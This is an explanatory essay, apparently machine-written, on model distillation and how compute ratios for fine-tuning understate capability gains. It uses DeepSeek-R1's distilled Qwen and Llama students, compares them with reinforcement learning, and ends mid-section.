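# Distillation from stronger models and the compute a fine-tuning budget leaves out

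## The compute ratio and the ceiling it is meant to measure

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it mostly to make small, cheap models that perform almost as well as large, expensive ones. It also complicates a common way of judging how far anyone can improve a model after its release, which is to compare the computing power used for the extra training with that used to train the original model.

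A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text, for instance to make the model follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that both stages use the same technical operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

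Developers who publish a base model's weights cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune the model. Anyone deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider its capability ceiling, which is the most that later training could enable it to do. People often assume that pretraining fixes this ceiling and that fine-tuning only brings out abilities the base model already has, which is called elicitation.

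Fine-tuning can be a form of distillation. A student model can learn from the probabilities its teacher assigns to each possible next token, or from text the teacher generates. In the second case, the student can be a released base model that is fine-tuned on the teacher's text. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned public Qwen and Llama models on the output of its own R1 model.

### Counting the compute

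The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The usual estimate for a training run is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the factor of six. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The training software then works backward through the model to find out how each weight contributed to the error. That costs about twice as much, another 4N. The estimate remains in use, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

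PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which a language model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by six gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the figure in the guidelines.

The compute ratio is fine-tuning compute divided by the pretraining compute of the base. Take a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter works on every token, and fine-tune it at the size at which its developer pretrained it. With d for the fine-tuning tokens, the ratio is

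6Nd / 6ND = d / D

The model's size cancels, leaving a ratio of token counts. A base model pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on 1.4 billion has a compute ratio of 0.1%, whether it has one billion parameters or a hundred billion. (Tokens count each time the model trains on them, so three passes over a dataset triple d.) Researchers disagree about whether N should include the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes how Kaplan's team left them out, while later work counted them. This doesn't affect the ratio as long as the pretraining and fine-tuning figures use the same N.

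One omission does not cancel out. The 6N figure leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this work equals the rest once the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width, which is the count of numbers that represent one token inside the model. For a width of 4,096, that is about 49,000 tokens. Distillation data often consist of reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which can be long. At 16,000 tokens, the true compute per token for a model of that width would be about a third above 6N. That difference hardly matters when the ratio is one in a thousand.

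### The ratio test

The ratio test is the inference from a small compute ratio to a small possible gain over the base. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A model's capability follows the compute that went into its training.
2. Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining took.
3. So fine-tuning can lift the model only slightly above its base.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The ratio test relies on this curve being very flat. When compute is used optimally, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so doubling the compute lowers loss by only about 3.4%, and adding 1% lowers it by about 0.05%. But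 loss doesn't measure capability directly. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues note in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that loss tracks compute smoothly, while performance on real tasks follows it less predictably, partly because fine-tuning can raise that performance with far less compute.

For most of the field's short history, fine-tuning has used little compute compared with pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after pretraining and found that the fine-tuning typically used under 1% of pretraining compute, and sometimes under 0.01%. This is changing at the leading laboratories. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU's AI Act was being drafted,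 but the compute that laboratories spend on training models to reason has since grown about tenfold every three to five months and could become the larger share. The ratio test is meant for outsiders who download a base model and fine-tune it on a modest budget, and their fine-tuning still uses little compute compared with pretraining.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler drew a cautious version of the conclusion in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They expected techniques applied after pretraining to keep improving, but thought them unlikely to let a model match one several generations ahead with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. They cited in support the survey by Davidson and colleagues, which also contains some of the best evidence against any stricter version of the conclusion.

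In their survey, Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements on different benchmarks. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after some enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would have needed an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Using 2.5% more compute only to extend pretraining would give a gain of 1.025. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 on a range of benchmarks from fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations, which takes a one-time addition of about 2.5% of training compute.

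Most of the other techniques in the survey scored above 5, and several of them involved no teacher. Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences, the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 0.3% of training compute. It scored above 3,900 for following instructions but showed no gain on many other language tasks. The team ran no experiments of its own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and stressed that an enhancement often helps in one domain, while more pretraining helps in nearly all of them. Even so, a small ratio does not guarantee a small gain on a particular task.

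In a more recent case from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. The training that produced this gain probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The comparison is weaker because Epoch is guessing that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and because o1 also uses more compute on each answer.

Distillation poses a more specific problem for the ratio test, which works only if the fine-tuning data carry no capability produced with compute elsewhere. Users of the test seldom state this premise. Under the formula 6ND, training the student on a token takes 6N operations, whether the token comes from an ordinary web page or from a worked solution by a much stronger model. Yet GPT-4 was one of the two teachers of Orca, a student with 13 billion parameters, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of around $50 million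 for the compute behind GPT-4. A ratio that counts only Orca's own training includes none of that compute.

Training a student model from a teacher involves three amounts of compute. Student-side compute is used to update the student's weights. Generation compute is what the teacher uses to produce the training data, including any samples the developer throws away. Teacher training compute is what went into the teacher's own pretraining and later training. The numerator of the compute ratio includes only student-side compute. Epoch AI observes that policies also typically count only the student's run and ignore the teacher's compute, which largely determines what the student can learn.

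### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos put a number on the ratio test. They were writing about legal compute thresholds, chiefly the one in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that has since been revoked. The order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could therefore stop pretraining below the threshold, call the rest of the training fine-tuning, and end up with a model that would have exceeded the threshold if trained in a single run.

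Counting all fine-tuning would close the gap, but at the price of sweeping in an enormous number of harmless projects. The model-sharing site Hugging Face alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's public model. So Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of fine-tuning that would detectably improve a model. They found that a 14.4% increase in training compute improves test loss by 2%, rounded the figure up, and proposed that fine-tuning should count towards the threshold once it passes 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several. (The European Commission draws a comparable line at one third, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.)

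They calculated this result in a footnote without using any fine-tuning runs, although they describe it as a result about fine-tuning. They put the standard deviation of loss at about 1%, so a drop of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that the improvement is real. They then assume that loss falls as compute to the power of −0.15, and solve for the compute needed to produce that drop. Since 0.98 raised to the power −1/0.15 is 1.144, the answer is 14.4% more compute.

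The data come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), better known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it produced. The team trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens from a mixture of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. These pretraining runs show how much a model gains from more text of the same kind, but not what happens when the extra text comes from a stronger model.

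The arithmetic has a further problem, even for more text of the same kind. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor set by the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training removes. The exponent of 0.15 describes only how the part above the floor shrinks when a developer scales N and D together, but the footnote applies it to the whole loss. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. Adding 14.4% more tokens at the same model size would lower the loss by about 0.3%, well within the noise that Pistillo and Villalobos assume. Lowering it by 2% would take about 2.6 times the original tokens.

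The constants are uncertain too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fit was inaccurate, because the fitting software had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. With their corrected values, the 2% drop would take more than seven times the tokens. This doesn't make the ratio test more lenient for small fine-tuning runs. If anything, it makes the test stricter for a developer who only adds more ordinary text, since 15% then achieves even less than the proposal supposes.

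However, fine-tuning data are rarely just more ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of fine-tuned models, all with fine-tuning compute below 10% of training compute, and remark that the effect on capabilities can be significant, particularly in narrow tasks. They propose a separate rule for distillation, which assumes a compute saving of up to about tenfold. But a base model fine-tuned on a teacher's text is a case of both fine-tuning and distillation. Under the 15% threshold alone, a billion tokens of a stronger model's solutions count the same as a billion tokens of web pages, which is almost nothing. A reader therefore can't tell from a reported compute ratio of 0.1% for such a model whether the fine-tuning added little or added capabilities that someone else had already used compute to develop.

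## What it took to distil DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen and Llama

DeepSeek's distilled models have compute ratios of about this size. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models made by distilling R1 into Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. DeepSeek has published the size of the training data and the students' test scores, so we can work out how much compute the students took and compare it with what they gained. It also trained one of the same base models without a teacher, and that model can be compared with the distilled ones. The scores are for those 2025 models and don't show what small models can do now.

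### The training data

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek improved R1's reasoning mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A maths answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Code has to pass a set of tests.

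DeepSeek trained the students on a dataset it had already built to train R1. After the first of R1's two stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the half-finished model answer a large set of reasoning questions several times each and kept only the correct answers, a method known as rejection sampling. Where a fixed rule could not grade an answer, another DeepSeek model, V3, compared it with the reference answer. DeepSeek also threw out traces that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 reasoning samples. About 200,000 more samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Many of these come from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3, and for some, V3 wrote reasoning to go before the answer.

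The reasoning samples came from the earlier checkpoint, which the paper labels R1-Dev2. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues credit all 800,000 samples to R1, which can't be literally true because R1 was trained on them. R1-Dev2 was somewhat weaker than R1. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students, R1-Dev2 scored 74.0% and R1 scored 79.8%.

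The exact counts are as follows. The last column multiplies samples by average length.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

Maths and code make up 92% of the tokens used to train the students. More than a fifth of the samples are general, but they are short, so they account for only 6% of the tokens.

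One of the published maths samples shows what a trace contains. The problem is to find the whole number that makes a certain minimum also a whole number. The model first treats it as a path on a grid, then switches to calculus and reaches a formula that looks too simple. It rechecks its steps, finds no mistake, factors an equation, rules out one of the two cases and arrives at 12, which it checks by substituting it into the formula. The student trains on all of this reasoning, including the rechecking, and on the short, tidy solution that follows.

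### Six students

DeepSeek trained the students with plain supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on the samples. It made two to three passes over the data, in batches of 64 samples of up to 32,768 tokens each. It did not apply reinforcement learning to the students. Guo and colleagues thought this could improve them substantially, but they wanted to demonstrate distillation by itself and left that step to other researchers.

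The six students started from different kinds of model. Three began as general-purpose base models: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two smallest began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the Qwen team had already specialised for mathematics, and the largest began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. For these last three, comparing the student with its starting model leaves out the adaptation done before DeepSeek began. Qwen2.5-32B is the best case to examine because it is an ordinary base model and DeepSeek used it again for the experiment without a teacher.

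### The student's bill

The compute for Qwen2.5-32B follows from the figures above and the 6ND formula:

- one pass: 804,745 samples × 5,355 tokens ≈ 4.3 billion tokens
- two to three passes: 8.6 to 12.9 billion tokens
- student-side compute: 6 × 32 billion × 8.6 to 12.9 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Qwen2.5 is usually reported to have been pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the compute ratio is about 0.05% to 0.07%. Pistillo and Villalobos would start to count fine-tuning at 15%, which is 200 to 300 times higher.

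None of the uncertainties changes the conclusion. If Qwen had pretrained on only half as many tokens, the ratio would still be at most 0.14%. The 6N estimate leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which adds roughly a tenth for samples of this length in a model of this size, and somewhat more for the longest ones. Qwen and Llama also split text into tokens differently, so the token count would vary slightly between students.

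Training the 32B student would also cost little money. If an H800, the chip DeepSeek used for R1, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak, the training would take 1,100 to 1,700 chip-hours. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Guo and colleagues assume, this would cost $2,300 to $3,400, excluding the cost of training R1 and generating the data.

Most of the compute is due to the length of the traces. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off, and the outputs with reasoning were 5 to 20 times longer. At that ratio, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on ordinary answers to the same questions might have taken around 0.01% of pretraining compute or less. Training on the longer outputs did make a student of a given size more accurate. A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion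 parameters scored 66.3% on open-ended maths after training on traces, against 45.0% after training on ordinary answers. But they also found that, for the same training compute, a larger student trained on ordinary answers usually did as well or better. Distilling long reasoning takes very little compute compared with pretraining, though it is among the more compute-intensive ways to learn from a teacher.

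### What the students gained

The scores below are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt, averaged over several attempts. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond covers science, and LiveCodeBench has recent programming-contest problems. The compute column shows the result of the calculation above for each model size.

| Starting model | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
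|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.08–0.12 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.36–0.54 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41–0.62 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.7–1.1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.7–2.5 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 3.6–5.4 | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.0%. Both were leading commercial models at the time, though neither was a reasoning model like R1. Guo and colleagues call it remarkable that a student with 1.5 billion parameters beat the best closed models, which it did on these maths tests. This smallest student had become very good at mathematics for its size, but it did not match those models in science or coding. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, against 49.9% for GPT-4o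 and 65.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got about half of GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench.

The students' scores depended on the starting model, even with the same training data. Within the Qwen family, larger students scored higher on every test. The 70B Llama student has more than twice the parameters of the 32B Qwen student, but it scored slightly lower on AIME, about the same on LiveCodeBench and a little higher on GPQA Diamond. Among the smaller students, the one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the one from Llama-3.1-8B in maths and slightly lower in code, as expected from a maths specialist.

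DeepSeek in effect trained a seventh student on the way to R1, when it fine-tuned its own 671-billion-parameter base on the same 800,000 samples, again for two to three passes. That model, R1-Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME, 71.2% on GPQA Diamond and 64.6% on LiveCodeBench. Qwen2.5-32B, with about a twentieth of the total parameters, came within six points of it on AIME but was nine points behind on GPQA Diamond, which requires a good deal of scientific knowledge.

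Judging the ratio test also requires knowing what the students could do before distillation. Guo and colleagues compare the students with GPT-4o and Claude in their results table but leave out the models the students started from. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives MATH-500 scores for two of them. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved 13.4% of the problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 65.2%. After distillation, DeepSeek measured 89.1% for the Llama model and 92.8% for the Qwen model.

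These rises are too large to be testing noise, but their exact size means little. Javaheri and colleagues limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed 32,768. Base models also do badly on such tests partly because they haven't been trained to answer questions. Reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher, raised the Llama model's score from 13.4% to 59.0% and the Qwen model's from 65.2% to 77.6%. Much of the improvement from base model to distilled student is therefore possible without a teacher, so it is fairer to compare distillation with reinforcement learning than with the base model.

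### The same base without a teacher

To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model for more than 10,000 reinforcement learning steps on maths, code and science questions, then tested it against the student distilled from R1.

| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
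| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled student won on every test, and by almost 26 points on AIME, or nearly eight of the 30 problems. The reinforcement-learning run performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's reasoning model of the same size, so it was not an obvious failure. QwQ scored 50.0% on AIME and 41.9% on LiveCodeBench.

Guo and colleagues give the settings of this run but not its total compute, which takes some estimating. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers, so 10,000 steps produced about 5.1 million. The average length of these answers is the unknown. DeepSeek's maths samples average about 6,100 tokens, and the finished R1 used about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. A base model starts with much shorter answers, which grow as training goes on. Assume an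 average of 6,000 tokens over the whole run. Each token then costs

- 2N operations for the model to write it,
- 6N to train on it, and
- 2N for a reference copy of the model to process it, which keeps the training from drifting too far.

That makes 10N FLOP per token. With 31 billion tokens and 32 billion parameters, the total is about 10²² FLOP, which is 0.3% of pretraining compute and four to six times the compute used to train the distilled student. The estimate is proportional to the assumed answer length, but the run probably used more compute than the student's training, because answers would have to average less than about 1,000 to 1,500 tokens for it not to. Even if every answer had reached the 32,768-token limit, 10,000 steps would have used only about 1.6% of pretraining compute.

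Ranking these two models by student-side compute, as the ratio test does, puts them in the wrong order. Both were fine-tuned from the same base model, but the one with a compute ratio of about 0.06% is much stronger than the one with a ratio of about 0.3%. The test would also have predicted small gains for both, yet even the weaker model scored 47.0% on AIME, three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

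The experiment does not isolate the teacher's effect perfectly, because the two runs used different questions and the distillation data included general tasks that the reinforcement learning left out. DeepSeek also reported only one reinforcement learning run on this base. R1's skill came from reinforcement learning too, but on a much larger base model. With nearly the same settings (512 answers per step, 10,400 steps, and a higher length limit towards the end), DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. So reinforcement learning alone can produce scores above the distilled student's when the base is large enough. In this experiment it did not bring Qwen2.5-32B to the same level, though Qwen2.5-32B could learn from text written by a model that had reached it.

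DeepSeek's results with smaller models were similar, with one exception. Its early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The exception was a run of about 10,000 steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model from August 2024. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the Qwen team's instruction-tuned version. Guo and colleagues chose this base because it came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and so could not have learned from reasoning traces on the web. The distilled 7B student scored much higher, at 55.5%, but it started from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so only part of the difference is due to the teacher.

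### A better reinforcement-learning recipe

DeepSeek concluded from these runs that small models relying on large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. Later work has weakened the second claim. Javaheri and colleagues tested three public models built from Qwen2.5-32B. One was DeepSeek's distilled student, and the other two were trained by reinforcement learning with DAPO and SimpleRL-Zoo, recipes that other groups published in 2025. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and two sets of competition problems, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

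| Qwen2.5-32B after | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 94.4 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| Distillation from R1 | 93.1 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 85.1 |

The DAPO model beat the distilled student on all three tests. The two reinforcement-learning recipes differed by 8.5 points, almost four times DAPO's lead over distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that the SimpleRL-Zoo run used questions too easy for a model of this size. If the choice of questions can matter that much, a single run like DeepSeek's is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

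The tests in the table are easy for models of this strength, and easy tests narrow the gaps between models, so the table does not reverse DeepSeek's result. In DeepSeek's own figures, the distilled student led the reinforcement-learning run by 26 points on AIME but by less than three on MATH-500. The comparison in the table did not include AIME, and a two-point lead on easier tests does not establish which model would do better on it.

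The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer probably also hurts the distilled student. Its training samples in maths average three times that length, so on harder problems it may hit the limit before it reaches an answer. Javaheri and colleagues also had each model give its single most likely answer, a setting that DeepSeek avoids because it makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves. On MATH-500 they measured 90.2% for the distilled student, about four points below DeepSeek's own measurement of 94.3%. That gap is larger than DAPO's lead on the test. The DAPO model might also score higher with a longer limit, so it remains unknown how the two would rank in a fair comparison.

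In a broader comparison of eight smaller base models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning beat distillation on seven. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tends to answer maths questions by writing a program and then making up its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit because the made-up outputs were often right, while distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no programs.

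These smaller experiments used a much weaker form of distillation than DeepSeek's. The usual teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and students built on the weaker bases were trained on roughly 8,000 traces once each, while DeepSeek's were trained on 800,000 traces two or three times. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.2% after the small-scale distillation and 59.0% after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's student, which started from the same base, scored 89.1% under more generous test conditions. A better teacher did not necessarily help. When Javaheri and colleagues switched to DeepSeek's distilled 14B model as the teacher for Qwen2.5-7B, the student's average fell from 80.1% to 76.1%. With Qwen3-14B, another model trained to reason at length, it fell to 54.4%, well below the base model's 70.0% without fine-tuning. The token limit may explain these drops too, since it most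 affects students that copy long reasoning.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than DeepSeek's. On hard problems, with a teacher as strong as R1 and 800,000 of its traces, distillation beat the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek could do on the same base in 2025, and it used a fraction of the student-side compute. The claim that small models cannot get as far by themselves now looks doubtful for ordinary competition maths, and nobody has settled it on equal terms for AIME-level problems. Whether the compute for reinforcement learning was "enormous" depends on the comparison. The reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B used far more compute than fine-tuning the student, but by the estimate above it still used well under 1% of the compute needed to pretrain the model.

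Developers can also combine the two methods. Javaheri and colleagues applied distillation and then reinforcement learning to five of their smaller base models, and the combination beat either method alone on all five. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average score was 19.8% after distillation, 24.3% after reinforcement learning and 30.5% after both. DeepSeek stopped after distillation, so its six students probably score below the highest level their base models could reach.

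## How a teacher's outputs pass on capability, and what they fail to pass on

Qwen2.5-32B generated about five million answers in DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run, yet it ended up weaker at maths and code than the same base model trained on 800,000 distillation samples. Much of the difference is due to search. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a good solution by trial and error before it can learn from it, whereas in distillation the teacher has already found the solutions and the developer can discard its failed attempts.

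### Finding a solution and copying one

Suppose a base model solves a maths problem once in 1,000 tries, and each try is 6,000 tokens long, about the average for DeepSeek's maths samples. Generating a token takes 2N operations and training on one takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters.

- Finding one correct solution: 1,000 tries × 6,000 tokens × 2N = 12,000,000N operations on average
- Learning from one correct trace: 6,000 tokens × 6N = 36,000N operations

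The search takes about 333 times as much compute as the training. The model needs a thousand tries on average to succeed once, but there is a 37% chance that a thousand tries all fail. It needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning compares 16 answers to each question. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries will get all 16 wrong 98.4% of the time.

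Even a successful attempt gives the model little information. If the solution depends on ten decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time, it gets all ten right once in 1,024 tries. A failed attempt scores 0, which doesn't show which decision was wrong. A correct trace from the teacher shows the right choice at all ten points, and training adjusts the student at every token, most strongly where the student assigned the teacher's choice a low probability. If this raised the chance of getting each decision right from 50% to 80%, the student would solve the problem 10.7% of the time, about a hundred times as often as before.

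Reinforcement learning would then have successes to reinforce, because 84% of groups of 16 would contain at least one. This may partly explain why Javaheri and colleagues got their best results from distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The 80% is an assumption. A real student has to learn from many traces and apply what it learns to new problems, since memorising one solution is of little use.

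Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by an AI company that sells access to fine-tuning tools, describes the same difference in terms of information. The score at the end of an attempt provides a fixed amount of information however long the attempt is, while the information from a teacher grows with the number of tokens. In the example above, the score of one attempt provides about 0.01 bits on average, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

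An experiment in the post comes close to isolating how much compute search takes. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The two models had the same size and pretraining, so the teacher's only advantage was what it had found through reinforcement learning. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, where reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation could also use shorter answers and smaller batches, so Thinking Machines estimated that it took 50 to 100 times less compute overall. In another run, the student made 5,120 attempts at a single maths problem and still came close to the teacher's AIME score. It must have learned a general way of working, since one problem could not have taught it the answers to the AIME problems.

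The saving covers only the student's training. Someone still had to pay for the 70 updates that produced the teacher.

### Three ways to use a teacher

Developers can use three methods to pass on what a teacher has learned, and these differ in who writes the text and how much access to the teacher they require.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student gets at each token | Access needed |
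|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | The token the teacher wrote | The text alone |
| Matching token probabilities | Usually the teacher or a person | The teacher's probability for every possible token | The teacher's probabilities, and normally a shared way of splitting text into tokens |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A grade for the token the student wrote | The teacher's probabilities for text the student supplies, and normally shared tokens |

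Training on text requires only the text, so it works with a closed model or a dataset that someone else has published. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives two reasons why this method dominates the distillation of reasoning. Companies with closed models often don't reveal token probabilities, and model families split text into tokens differently, so one model's probabilities don't line up with another's. DeepSeek had full access to R1, but R1's probabilities wouldn't have lined up with those of Qwen and Llama.

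*The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects, lists uses for a teacher besides writing worked solutions, such as comparing answers or checking them during reinforcement learning. A developer might also use a stronger model to train a small data-processing tool, then train a new model on the tool's output, which makes it hard to say how much of the new model's ability came from the original teacher.

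A student trained on a teacher's text only practises in situations the teacher got into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has seen no examples of how to recover, and each later step can take it further from its training data. Traces like R1's, which include rechecking and false starts, probably reduce this problem, but they only show how to recover from the teacher's mistakes.

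Matching token probabilities gives the student more information per token. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60%, "hence" 30% and "but" 10%. A written trace shows the student only one of these words, while the probabilities show all three and their relative likelihood. The student then minimises

−Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training on text is the special case in which p is 1 for the token on the page and 0 for all the others. Given enough samples, text leads towards the same target, so the probabilities mainly save data.

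In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied this method in pretraining, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, a measure of how well it predicted text. They also found that distillation beat ordinary pretraining only up to a certain amount of student compute, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer who would have to train a teacher for only one student would do better to use that compute to train the student directly. The finding concerns pretraining and may not carry over to fine-tuning on reasoning traces, but it suggests that distillation saves compute largely because someone else has already trained the teacher or because many students share it.

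In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher grades every token. The version that Thinking Machines used gives each token the score

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −3.9 (in natural logarithms). If both give it 50%, the score is 0. The student is therefore trained on its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning, but the token scores also show where each mistake began.

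In one example from the post, the student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it was predictable from the text before it.

The teacher has to evaluate text it did not write, which an ordinary chat service does not allow. LMSYS (2026) describes how the training framework Miles does this with a teacher running on its own server. The server receives the student's tokens, sometimes with alternative tokens from the student, and returns the teacher's probabilities for them.

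On-policy distillation also needs a student that is already fairly good. The teacher grades only what the student writes, so it can't reward the right approach if the student never tries it. Thinking Machines notes that training on text can make new tokens likely, while on-policy grading selects among those the student already produces. Developers therefore tend to train the student on the teacher's text first.

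### The compute for on-policy distillation

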